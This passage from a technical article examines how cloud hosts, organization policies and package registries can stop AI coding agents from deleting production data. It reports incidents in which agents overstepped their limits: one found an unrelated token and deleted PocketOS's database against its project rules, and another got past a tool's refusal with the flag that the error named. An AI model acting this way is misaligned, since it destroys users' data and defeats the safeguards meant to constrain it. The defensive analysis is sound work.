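Separate roles help only if the agent can't use the more powerful ones. Developers often keep a project's passwords in a single settings file, and if the migration role's password is there, the agent can use it. The password is safer in the deployment system, which can apply migrations after a change has merged. A migration that drops a table then has to pass whatever review the branch requires, though the reviewer still has to notice the drop. Prisma 8 helps by labeling each step of a migration and marking those that destroy data as destructive.

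Some hosts go further and apply the changes themselves, as Replit does when a user publishes a new version. In July 2026 Prisma announced a similar service for the databases it hosts, but hadn't yet released it. A developer or agent would send a request, and Prisma would back up the database and run the migration. It could also try the migration on a copy of the production database first. The agent would need only a token for making requests, not the database password. Madden doesn't mention a person approving each request, so an agent might still be able to request a migration that deletes a column. A team that wants a second person to approve requests would have to arrange that itself.

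### Is a setting that the caller can clear worth anything?

Deletion protection seems unlikely to stop an agent with an administrator's credential, because the agent can usually turn it off and then delete the database. The error message may even include instructions for doing so. AWS's *How do I turn on accidental delete protection for my DynamoDB tables?* reproduces a message with the instruction to disable deletion protection first, and AWS's message for Aurora is similar.

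Deletion protection can prevent accidental deletions, though it wouldn't stop someone determined to delete the database. Most deletions by agents in the recorded cases look more like accidents, such as a wrong address or a misread name. If an agent means to delete a test database but names the production one, the server's refusal shows that somebody wanted to keep that database. The agent could override the setting, but the refusal may be enough to make it check the name. A cleanup script that deletes everything on a list would also fail on the protected databases, unless it was written to clear the setting first.

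In the Prisma incident on the Supabase project, the agent mistook a destructive command for a comparison and stopped when it saw the damage, so a refusal at the first dropped table would probably have saved the data. In the Prisma incident with 87 tables, the tool did refuse, but by Madden's account the agent used the flag that the error message named. Deletion protection is a little harder to get around because the agent has to make a separate call to change the setting, but an agent that treats every error as something to fix can do that in a few seconds.

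An administrator can attach a policy to an important table that denies deletion to everyone except one role. Joe's agent would then get an authorization error, even if it turned off deletion protection first. It might still be able to remove the policy, depending on Joe's other permissions. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes a similar precaution, which is to require several people to approve the removal of a lien that a project's owner could otherwise remove alone.

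The extra call can also trigger an alert. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024) is a rule for security software that does this whenever someone turns the setting off, because attackers may do so before deleting a database. Someone who sees the alert might be able to step in, but an agent can send the delete call as soon as the change takes effect.

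## Can a deletion be undone once the server has accepted it?

An alert that comes too late to stop a deletion can still help if a copy of the data exists. Cloud services keep several kinds of copy, but deleting a database or bucket also deletes some of the copies that protect it.

| Mechanism | What it restores | How long it lasts | If someone deletes the parent resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The deleted resource, as it was | A fixed window, such as 48 hours for a disk on the hosting service Railway | Restorable until the window ends |
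| Versioning in S3 | Earlier copies of each file | Until someone deletes the copies or a cleanup rule removes them | AWS won't delete the bucket while copies remain |
| Point-in-time recovery in RDS | The whole database at a chosen moment | Up to 35 days | Lost, unless the caller asks AWS to keep the automated backups |
| Final snapshot in RDS | The database just before its deletion | Until someone deletes the snapshot | Survives |
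| Backup in another account | The data as of the last copy | As long as the second account keeps it | Survives |
| Retention lock | A locked file or backup | At least until a set date | Survives |

### A waiting period, and a call without one

AWS's Recycle Bin applies soft delete to virtual machine disks, snapshots of those disks, and machine images. According to AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*, a customer who restores a resource before its retention period ends can use it as before, but after that AWS deletes it permanently. Recycle Bin doesn't cover RDS databases. AWS also waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, because data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable without it.

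A waiting period helps only if it applies to the call the agent makes. On 24 April 2026 an agent used a call with no waiting period to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

PocketOS kept the database on a Railway *volume* (a disk that Railway attaches to a running service). Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It deleted a volume to try to fix the mismatch.

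The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, which programs use to manage services there. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As in the Replit case, the agent's answer is weak evidence of the cause. But the guess would have been easy to make, because the request contained only the volume's ID and nothing to indicate its environment. By Crane's account, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

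Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens already existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, but the token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

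These scopes limit where a token works. The only limits Abdelwahab mentions on what a token can do are for outside apps that a user has authorized. Even at the narrowest setting, then, a token for managing production domains could probably have deleted a production volume. A token limited to staging would have failed to delete it.

### The dashboard had an undo window

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring it. Deleting a volume through the API erased it immediately. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, later described the API call as a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay.

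Railway's staff already knew that API deletions were treated differently from dashboard deletions. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had two volumes attached to the same place and had deleted the wrong one with the API call later used in the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the API documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

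Railway also couldn't undo some deletions made in other ways. Around March, vitalife360dental asked Railway in *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION* to restore a project that contained a running business's database. Railway replied that deleting a project from the command line skipped the trash and that it couldn't restore the project. In davidmreed's *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, a failed import deleted a service and its volume, and Railway couldn't undo that deletion either.

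None of these customers blamed an agent, but coding agents normally use the command line, the API and Terraform, which lacked the undo window.

### Did PocketOS lose any data?

Crane thought at first that the deletion could be undone. But according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to pick up cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

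Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Crane also announced the recovery. Leib (2026) cites both Crane and Railway as sources for it in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Railway recovered the more recent data too.

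Other accounts differ. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports a restoration from the three-month-old backup. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists "significant data loss". Both fit the situation on the Saturday, before the recovery. Crane's later confirmation deserves more weight because he had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate the recovery's success.

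PocketOS probably got all the deleted data back. Some rental firms had spent that weekend using the old copy and rebuilding bookings by hand, and Railway's account doesn't explain how anyone combined those records with the recovered ones.

Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane had notified him publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday, and *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) dates Crane's confirmation to Monday, so PocketOS waited about two days for its data.

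The recovery also relied on copies that PocketOS couldn't see. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He also says the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on the website, which suggests some may still have existed. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane had to wait for Railway's staff to restore the data.

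### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message.

A hosting company can add a delay more easily than a confirmation step. Automated scripts have always relied on Railway's API to act on any valid request, so a confirmation step would break them. With a soft delete, the API still returns a success message, and only what happens to the data afterward changes.

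That success message can be confusing. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon, August 2026) describes a case in which Railway's command-line tool and API both showed a volume as deleted when it was still there. The customer tried five times before learning that the first attempt had worked and that Railway was holding the volume for 48 hours. An agent could easily assume that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

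Railway's automated support reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* says that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the window. An agent therefore can't make the deletion permanent early, whatever token it holds. The automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* says that the volume is frozen during the window and that the way to recover it is the link Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.

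Someone has to read that email in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes because his customers depended on the database every day. A company might not notice the loss of an archive or a monthly reporting database until the following week.

### The snapshots that went with the database

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, AWS recovered data for another customer, Alexey Grigorev, from a copy he couldn't see. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February, Claude Code deleted its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*).

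Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS with Terraform. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a *state file*, which Grigorev had left on his old computer when he recently switched to a new one. When Claude ran Terraform on the new computer, Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began building a second set.

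Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Claude began deleting them one by one with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because deleting the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the production resources, so Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

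Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. By Grigorev's account, that mistake caused the duplicates, but production was deleted because the old list came back during the cleanup.

RDS had made its nightly backup at 2 a.m. that day. Grigorev could see a record of the backup in the AWS console, but the backup itself was gone. AWS support told him that the request had clearly specified deleting everything.

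Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get a response within an hour, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support found a snapshot on AWS's side that didn't appear in his account. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes and an escalation to an internal team, AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev was fortunate that AWS helped him, and other customers can't count on the same. While he waited, he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. If the deletion request had included a final snapshot, he could have restored the database himself that night.

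He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so a `destroy` command won't delete them, and stores further copies in S3 with versioning turned on. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that the backup can be restored. It keeps that database until the next night's is ready. He also turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform.

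### A valid SQL statement has no undo window

Railway's 48-hour window has the same gap as most deletion protection. It applies only when someone deletes the volume itself.

After Railway published its account of the PocketOS recovery, a customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on its support forum, asking for help with a similar loss. The customer runs a children's science education business, whose PostgreSQL database held bookings, customer records and financial records. Someone or something had run `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` on it, which deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. The post doesn't mention an agent.

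The customer asked for the disaster backups that Abdelwahab had described. Railway replied that the two cases were different. At PocketOS, the agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own API, and Railway has safeguards for that. Here, the volume and the database server were both working normally, and the server had carried out a valid command from a user. Railway couldn't reverse the command without backups that the customer had set up.

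A copy of the disk from the previous night would contain the dropped tables however they were deleted, so the explanation is incomplete. Railway may not keep such copies for this purpose, or may not be able to restore them for one customer on request. Either way, the customer couldn't restore from one. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from the server's log.

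The customer accepted the explanation, but suggested that the PocketOS post had led people to overestimate Railway's protections. The thread ended with a request for better defaults, such as a database trigger to catch destructive commands or a scheduled export to separate storage.

A similar loss happened in August 2026. A Railway customer reported in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* that a run had used the production database's address for a shadow database, the same mistake that emptied the Supabase database a few weeks earlier. Railway replied automatically that its databases are unmanaged, so it had no automatic snapshots to restore from.

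### Rewinding the database

*Point-in-time recovery* can undo a statement like that. Database servers log every change they make. If the service periodically saves a full copy of the database and continuously archives the log, it can rebuild the database as it was at any moment between copies. To undo the DROP SCHEMA, Railway would load the last full copy from before 8:45 that morning, then replay the logged changes up to the second before the command ran.

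According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, the platform saves a full copy of a PostgreSQL database every week and a smaller copy of the changes every day, and keeps enough of them to go back about four weeks. For MySQL, it saves a full copy every day and goes back seven days. MySQL support became generally available in October 2026 (Railway, *Changelog #0310*, 2026).

Customers have to turn this on, and it covers only the period after the first full copy, so turning it on after a bad command won't undo that command.

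Railway restores data into a new database and leaves the original running. The customer can then switch the application to the new database or copy back only the missing rows. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) announced a command that restores a PostgreSQL database to a chosen time. If an agent picks the wrong time, it creates a useless extra database but leaves the original unharmed. A restore that overwrote the original could turn a partial loss into a total one.

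The rebuilt database will also be missing any valid changes made after the bad command. If the command ran at 8:45 and someone notices at noon, the team has to find the valid orders placed in between in the damaged database and add them by hand. This is fairly easy after a single dropped table, but much harder if an agent spent three hours making small wrong changes while customers were also using the system.

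Point-in-time recovery doesn't always survive deletion of the database itself. In RDS, it depends on automated backups, which AWS deletes with the instance by default. DynamoDB is safer because if someone deletes a table with point-in-time recovery turned on, AWS automatically makes a final backup and keeps it for 35 days.

Railway stores the archive in a separate bucket, so losing a volume doesn't necessarily delete the archive. But turning off recovery for a single-server database prepares a change that deletes the archive once someone deploys it. The bucket's credential also allows writing, because Railway doesn't offer a read-only version, so an agent that can read the database's settings may be able to damage the archive needed for recovery.

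### Copies the credential can't delete

The copies described so far are mostly in the same account as the original. A developer's administrator login often has access to both, and so does an agent that uses it.

When a caller deletes a file from an S3 bucket with versioning on, for example, S3 keeps the data and adds a *delete marker* that hides the file. Removing the marker brings the file back, so an agent's ordinary delete command can be undone. But if a caller deletes a specific version, S3 erases that version permanently. An agent that is asked to remove the bucket, and gets an error saying it isn't empty, may well write a script that deletes every version.

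A backup in another account survives the deletion if the developer's login doesn't work there. The production account sends copies to the second account, which only a few people can log in to. The developer's agent could then delete everything in production, including the local backups, and still not reach the copies. This protection fails if the developer's laptop also has a login for the backup account.

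According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps regular backups for 6, 27 or 89 days depending on the schedule, but wiping the volume deletes them all. Only exports of the database survive the deletion of the project or volume, so Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends a scheduled job that exports the whole database and uploads the file to a bucket. The bucket can be on Railway or at another storage company. Another company is the better choice, since an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS could probably delete a Railway bucket too.

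A *retention lock* protects a copy even from people who can log in to the account that holds it. With S3 Object Lock, a company sets a date for each version of a file, or a default period for the whole bucket, and S3 blocks deletion of the version until then. Someone can still hide the file with a delete marker or upload a new version, but the locked version remains.

Object Lock has two modes. In *governance mode*, accounts with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the version early. In *compliance mode*, nobody in the account, including its owner, can do either, and nobody can shorten the lock period. AWS's backup service has a similar lock for its *vaults*, the containers where it stores backups. An administrator can cancel a vault's compliance-mode lock during a grace period of at least three days, after which the lock is permanent.

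Compliance mode is the strongest protection in this section, but it also makes mistakes the hardest to undo. If someone locks the wrong files for seven years, the company has to pay to store them for that long. An agent can make the same mistake, so companies need to be careful about granting permission to set long locks. Many would start with governance mode and a short lock period, perhaps 30 days, which is long enough to notice most deletions.

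A lock only keeps a backup from being deleted, so how much data a company loses depends on how recent the backup is. Grigorev's backups ran at 2 a.m., and Terraform deleted the database at about 11 p.m. Even with every backup locked, his students would have lost 21 hours of submissions. Archiving the log as well would reduce that to a few minutes, as long as the agent can't delete the archive either.

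## How do organization-wide cloud policies refuse calls that an account's administrator could make?

A locked backup limits how much a company loses after a deletion. A company can also stop an administrator's login from deleting the data by setting an *organization policy*, a rule that covers a group of cloud accounts or projects and that their own administrators can't override.

In AWS, an account holds resources and the logins used to manage them. Companies often keep production in one account and testing in another, and join the accounts into an organization. The account that creates the organization is its *management account*, and the rest are *member accounts*. The company can sort member accounts into *organizational units*, for example one for production.

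AWS's main organization policy is the *service control policy* (SCP), which limits what users and roles in member accounts may do. A company can attach an SCP to a single account, an organizational unit or the whole organization.

### How AWS decides on a request

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. Joe gets his permissions from policies attached to his role. If he is a full administrator, they allow every action on every resource in the account. Some resources, such as buckets, also have their own policies, which list who may use them.

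An SCP never grants a permission. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an action goes through only if Joe's own policies and every level of the organization above his account allow it. By default, AWS attaches an SCP that allows everything. A company can replace it with a list of permitted actions, but if it removes the default without replacing it, every call from the member accounts fails. Keeping the default and adding specific denials is simpler.

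An explicit denial is also stronger than a missing permission. If Joe's role has no permission to read a bucket, the bucket's own policy can sometimes grant it, as AWS explains. But an explicit denial in Joe's own policies or in an organization policy overrides any permission he has elsewhere.

When a request arrives, AWS collects facts about it, including the caller's role, the action, the resource, the time and the network address. If a deny rule matches those facts, AWS refuses the request. Otherwise, it checks for the permissions the request needs. Because the facts include the time, a company could deny all changes to production between two dates. That would be a server-enforced code freeze, which SaaStr didn't have on Replit.

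*How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a post on a personal blog, describes a user with full administrator rights who couldn't create an access key because a service control policy (SCP) denied it. Access keys are the kind of long-lived credentials that agents find on laptops.

### A policy that reserves deletion for one role

Suppose Joe's company attaches this SCP to its production unit:

```json
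{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyEmergencyRoleDeletes",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
        "rds:DeleteDBCluster",
        "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
        "rds:DeleteDBClusterSnapshot",
        "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup",
        "rds:DeleteDBClusterAutomatedBackup",
        "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
        "s3:DeleteBucket",
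        "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/emergency-delete"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy denies the listed actions on every resource unless the caller is using a role named `emergency-delete`. The first six actions affect RDS databases and their backups, and the last permanently deletes old file versions in S3. In a bucket with versioning on, an ordinary delete only hides a file, so the policy does not deny it. Files in a bucket without versioning are still at risk, but denying ordinary deletes would break every application that removes files.

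When a call is made with a role, AWS checks the condition against the role's identifier, regardless of who is using the role. Joe is an administrator, so he could change the rules about who may use the emergency role, or create a role with that name if the account doesn't have one. The company therefore needs a second statement that denies changes to that role.

The organization's service control policies (SCPs) should also stop administrators from closing the account or removing it from the organization, because SCPs no longer apply to an account that leaves. AWS does some of this itself in a new version of its service, which is so far open to a limited number of customers. In that version, AWS writes the SCPs and the project's owners can't change them. One statement, "BlockOrgEscape", denies closing the account.

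Attaching the policy to the testing unit too would be a nuisance, since developers and agents often delete test databases. The policy also hinders some routine work in production. RDS offers *blue/green deployments*, in which a team tries an upgrade on a copy of the database and then switches over to it. The call that removes such a deployment can also need permission to delete databases, so cleaning up after an upgrade may require the emergency role.

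### Three attempts to delete the production database

In the first attempt, Joe's agent mistakes the production database for an old test one and runs `aws rds delete-db-instance` with his administrator role. His policies allow the call, but the SCP denies it, so RDS refuses. The result would be the same with Terraform or the AWS website, because both would send the request under Joe's role.

AWS's *Use guardrails to protect DynamoDB tables* shows the error an administrator gets when an SCP blocks the deletion of a table. The message ends "with an explicit deny in a service control policy". Unlike the deletion-protection errors described earlier, it doesn't name a setting to turn off. AWS says that to delete the table, an administrator would have to move the whole account to a maintenance unit without the SCP. That takes rights over the organization, which an administrator of one member account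 normally doesn't have.

The second attempt uses a login to the management account. SCPs don't apply to users and roles there, so if the database is in that account, the deletion goes through. A small company can easily end up in this position if it starts with one AWS account and later creates an organization from it, because that account becomes the management account with production still inside. SCPs won't protect the database until the company moves it to a member account.

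If the database is in a member account, the agent first has to switch to a role in that account, and the SCP applies to that role. But an administrator of the management account can detach the SCP, or turn off SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches all of them. Turning SCPs back on doesn't restore the attachments, so someone has to reattach them by hand. A management account login on a developer's laptop is therefore more dangerous than an administrator's login to production.

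In the third attempt, the agent goes back to Joe's administrator role and turns off the database's deletion protection before trying to delete it. The first call succeeds because the SCP doesn't deny changes to a database. The delete call then fails as it did in the first attempt. The data is safe, but deletion protection stays off. If someone later uses the emergency role to delete another database and types this one's name by mistake, RDS will no longer block the deletion.

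### Can a policy refuse only the change to deletion protection?

An organization-wide policy can't refuse only those RDS calls that turn off deletion protection, because it can refuse a call only on the basis of facts that AWS passes to it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* lists those facts, which include the database's engine, size, network and tags, but not its deletion protection. To protect the setting, a policy has to deny `ModifyDBInstance`, or `ModifyDBCluster` for a cluster, altogether or limit it to certain databases or callers.

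Denying the call altogether would block routine work, because teams also use it to add storage, move a database to a larger machine, upgrade its software and reset its main password. If the production database started running out of space at night, Joe would need the emergency role to add storage. Companies that use an emergency role for routine work get used to opening it, and it soon offers little protection.

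DynamoDB has the same problem because AWS puts deletion protection in the general `update-table` command. A policy that denies this call also stops people from deleting indexes, adjusting a table's capacity or changing its stream of updates.

One way to narrow the denial is to apply it only to databases with a certain tag, such as `environment: prod`. An administrator could remove the tag first, so the policy would also have to deny changes to those databases' tags. Another way is to exempt the role that the company's deployment system uses. Joe could then still change the database's settings, but only by merging a change to the code that describes the database, which his colleagues may have to review.

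I expect that denying deletion and getting an alert when someone turns off deletion protection is enough for most companies. Elastic, whose alert for this appeared earlier, recommends using SCPs to prevent deletion and also restricting who can modify databases. The second restriction matters because `ModifyDBInstance` also sets how long RDS keeps automated backups. An agent that sets this to zero turns the backups off, and the example policy wouldn't stop it.

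### Callers and commands outside the policy

SCPs don't apply to *service-linked roles*, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account. An agent can't log in as one of these roles, but it may be able to change the settings of a service that uses one, and the service could then delete something the agent couldn't.

Service control policies (SCPs) don't apply to identities from outside the organization. Suppose a bucket policy in the production account lets a contractor's account delete files. The SCP won't stop the contractor's agent from deleting them, because the agent's credential belongs to another company's account.

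AWS's *resource control policies* (RCPs) cover that case by capping what anyone, inside or outside the organization, may do to resources in member accounts. Like SCPs, they grant no permissions, and a request from one of the company's own users must be allowed by both SCPs and RCPs. RCPs work only with some services. *AWS Organizations Policies*, a guide on a personal site, lists S3 and the AWS services for passwords, encryption keys, message queues and temporary credentials, though AWS may have added others since. Going by that list, an RCP could protect the contractor's bucket but not an RDS database. RCPs also don't cover resources in the management account or actions by service-linked roles.

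Neither policy covers SQL sent over a direct database connection, because AWS never receives a request that it could refuse.

Some databases also accept SQL through an AWS service, the RDS Data API, and a policy can deny those calls. But AWS has no separate permissions for reading a table and dropping it, so denying the call that runs the SQL would stop both.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Policy, which checks requests against rules that a company assigns to a subscription (roughly an AWS account) or to a group of subscriptions. Most of these rules check the settings of a resource that someone is creating or changing. In December 2022 Microsoft added an effect called *denyAction*, which blocks an action instead. kenieva (2022) announced in *Prevent accidental deletions at scale using Azure Policy* that *denyAction* would block requests "regardless of user permissions".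 Deletion is still the only action it can block.

In an example from Microsoft, a rule protects database accounts tagged `environment: prod`. Azure refuses to delete them and, by default, also refuses to delete the resource group that contains them, though the rule can be written to allow the group's deletion. Deleting the whole subscription still deletes the databases. Someone could also remove the tag and then delete the databases, unless another rule prevents that.

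Microsoft's example also applies to particular resources rather than particular callers, so it has no equivalent of the emergency role. To delete a protected database, someone must first remove it from the rule's scope. The rule probably wouldn't stop a deletion sent to a storage account's own address either, because Azure Policy checks requests to the management address.

Google Cloud's Organization Policy product limits how people may configure resources. Google Cloud's *Add custom organization policies* explains how a company can write its own rule, called a custom constraint. Google checks the rule when someone creates a resource and, if the company chooses, when someone updates one, but not when someone deletes one.

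Unlike an SCP, a custom constraint requiring deletion protection on every database may still be able to block updates that turn it off while allowing others. This would work only if Google lets constraints read that setting for Cloud SQL, which a company should test before relying on it. The company should also check its existing databases, because once a constraint covers updates, Google blocks any change to a database that lacks deletion protection unless the change turns it on.

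A company on Google Cloud can refuse the deletion itself with a *deny policy*, which takes named permissions away from named users, whatever their roles allow. The company can attach the policy to the organization, a folder of projects or one project. Joe's company could deny everyone except an emergency group permission to delete databases. If it attached the policy to the organization, a project's owner couldn't remove it.

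### Credentials used from the wrong place

Companies can also limit the use of stolen credentials with a *data perimeter*, a set of policy conditions that refuse a call made with a valid credential if it comes from an unknown network, or if the caller or the resource belongs to an unknown account.

An SCP can deny requests unless they come from the company's office or VPN addresses, or from its private networks in AWS. If a malicious package copies Joe's key to a server outside those networks, the key is still valid, but AWS refuses requests from that server.

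AWS also gives an example SCP that denies uploads to buckets outside the caller's organization. If someone tricks an agent into copying customer files to a stranger's bucket with Joe's credential, AWS refuses the upload. The agent could still upload the files with a key supplied by the stranger, because the SCP doesn't apply to identities outside the organization.

The remaining condition checks the caller, so a bucket's policy or an RCP can refuse anyone from outside the organization, even if another policy on the bucket lets them in. AWS also has an RCP for services that act on a customer's behalf, which could otherwise become confused deputies like Hardy's compiler. It refuses a service's request to a bucket unless a resource in the company's organization triggered the request.

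An agent on Joe's laptop usually meets all of these conditions. It uses Joe's network connection and signs its requests with his credential, and the database it deletes belongs to his company. The perimeter is meant to catch a credential used away from its usual place, and Joe's is still on his laptop. An agent that runs on its maker's servers with Joe's key would fail the network check unless the company had allowed those servers' addresses.

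Data perimeters also take work to maintain. When an AWS service acts for Joe, its request may come from AWS's network, so a strict network rule would block it. AWS warns about this and provides conditions to exempt its own services. Some actions don't support the resource check, including every action in the service that provides disks for virtual machines.

### Marks on requests from AI agents

AWS marks requests made through its own MCP servers, so a policy can treat them differently from other requests. AWS launched four of these servers in preview in late 2025. One has a tool that can call more than 15,000 AWS operations.

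When Joe's agent uses that tool, the MCP server checks his credential and forwards the request to the right service under his identity. It also adds two facts about the request, which AWS described in March 2026. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of AWS's MCP servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is the name of the server. An SCP can use these to deny every request that agents send this way, only deletions, or only requests through one server.

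A command-line call never passes through an MCP server, so it isn't marked as having done so. The value that records this is false or missing, so a denial that requires it to be true doesn't apply.

Another of AWS's examples handles the command line differently, although AWS presents it as a way of choosing between MCP servers. It concerns EKS, the AWS service that runs clusters of containers. One statement allows EKS actions through the EKS server, and another denies them unless `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains that server's name. Command-line calls have no value for that key, and AWS treats a missing value as not equal to the name, so the second statement denies them too. Applied to Joe's role, the policy would also block his own EKS calls from the command line, his scripts and the AWS website, so it would suit a role that only agents use.

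AWS also records the name of the program that sent each request, but this isn't a reliable way to spot an agent because the caller supplies the name, and AWS warns that anyone can fake it. Even an accurate name wouldn't help much, since an agent that runs the AWS command-line tool would normally appear as that tool.

AWS used to control its MCP servers with separate permissions, including one for tools that only read and one for tools that also write, but it has since dropped them. AWS says that a policy denying them "no longer has any effect" and that companies need to rewrite it with the new facts. A company that blocked agents this way may not realize that the block is gone.

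According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, a call through one of its MCP servers still needs a separate permission to use MCP tools, in addition to permission for the underlying action. This lets a deny policy refuse tools by type. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows how to block every tool that can change anything, for a project or a whole organization. The rule treats a tool without a read-only label as one that can make changes, which is the safer default.

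Google's rules can also depend on which application obtained the login, so a company could accept calls from one approved agent program and refuse the rest. But the rules apply only to Google's own MCP servers. Google's command-line tool doesn't need the MCP permission, so an agent with a shell can still change or delete anything that Joe's account can.

A company can mark agents' requests itself by giving agents a separate role with a tag attached. AWS includes the tag with every request made under that role, whether from the command line or through an MCP server, so an SCP can deny deletions to any caller with the tag. Like any separate identity for agents, this works only if the agent can't use Joe's usual login.

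## What do package registries check before they accept a release?

Organization policies protect what a company keeps in its own cloud accounts, but developers also publish code that runs in other companies' systems. A *package* is a bundle of code that other programs can install and reuse, and a *registry* is a service that stores and delivers packages. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, which GitHub owns. Python developers use PyPI, and Rust developers use crates.io.

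Suppose Joe maintains `date-tools`, a JavaScript package that a few hundred other packages depend on. If his agent publishes a broken version, strangers' programs may install it the same day. His company's cloud policies don't apply to that upload, so only npm can reject it.

### Publishing from a laptop

Joe's computer sends npm the packaged files, a version number and a credential. npm checks that the credential's owner may publish `date-tools` and that no earlier release of the package used the same version number. For some kinds of credential, npm also requires a person to be present.

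If Joe has logged in with `npm login`, npm requires a second factor when he publishes, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. Since 9 December 2025, the login has expired after two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Joe's agent can use the login until it expires, but it can't tap the security key.

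Joe can also create a *granular access token* for scripts and choose which packages it covers. Since mid-October 2025, new tokens that can publish have lasted seven days by default and 90 days at most, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced. Those created since 5 November 2025 also require the second factor, unless their creator ticks a box to bypass two-factor authentication (2FA).

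A token set to bypass two-factor authentication can publish a release with nobody present, even if the package normally requires a second factor. If a developer made such a token for a release script and left it in a settings file, their coding agent can publish the package with one command. The developer can prevent this with a stricter package setting that disallows tokens altogether.

npm is phasing these bypass tokens out. Since 31 July 2026 they can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's publishing setup, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub aims to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027. Until then, the one in Joe's settings file still works.

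PyPI and crates.io require less at this point. PyPI requires two-factor authentication when people log in, but a program uploads files with an API token alone. crates.io logs people in through GitHub and also accepts an API token from `cargo publish`, the command that releases a Rust package.

### Staging a release

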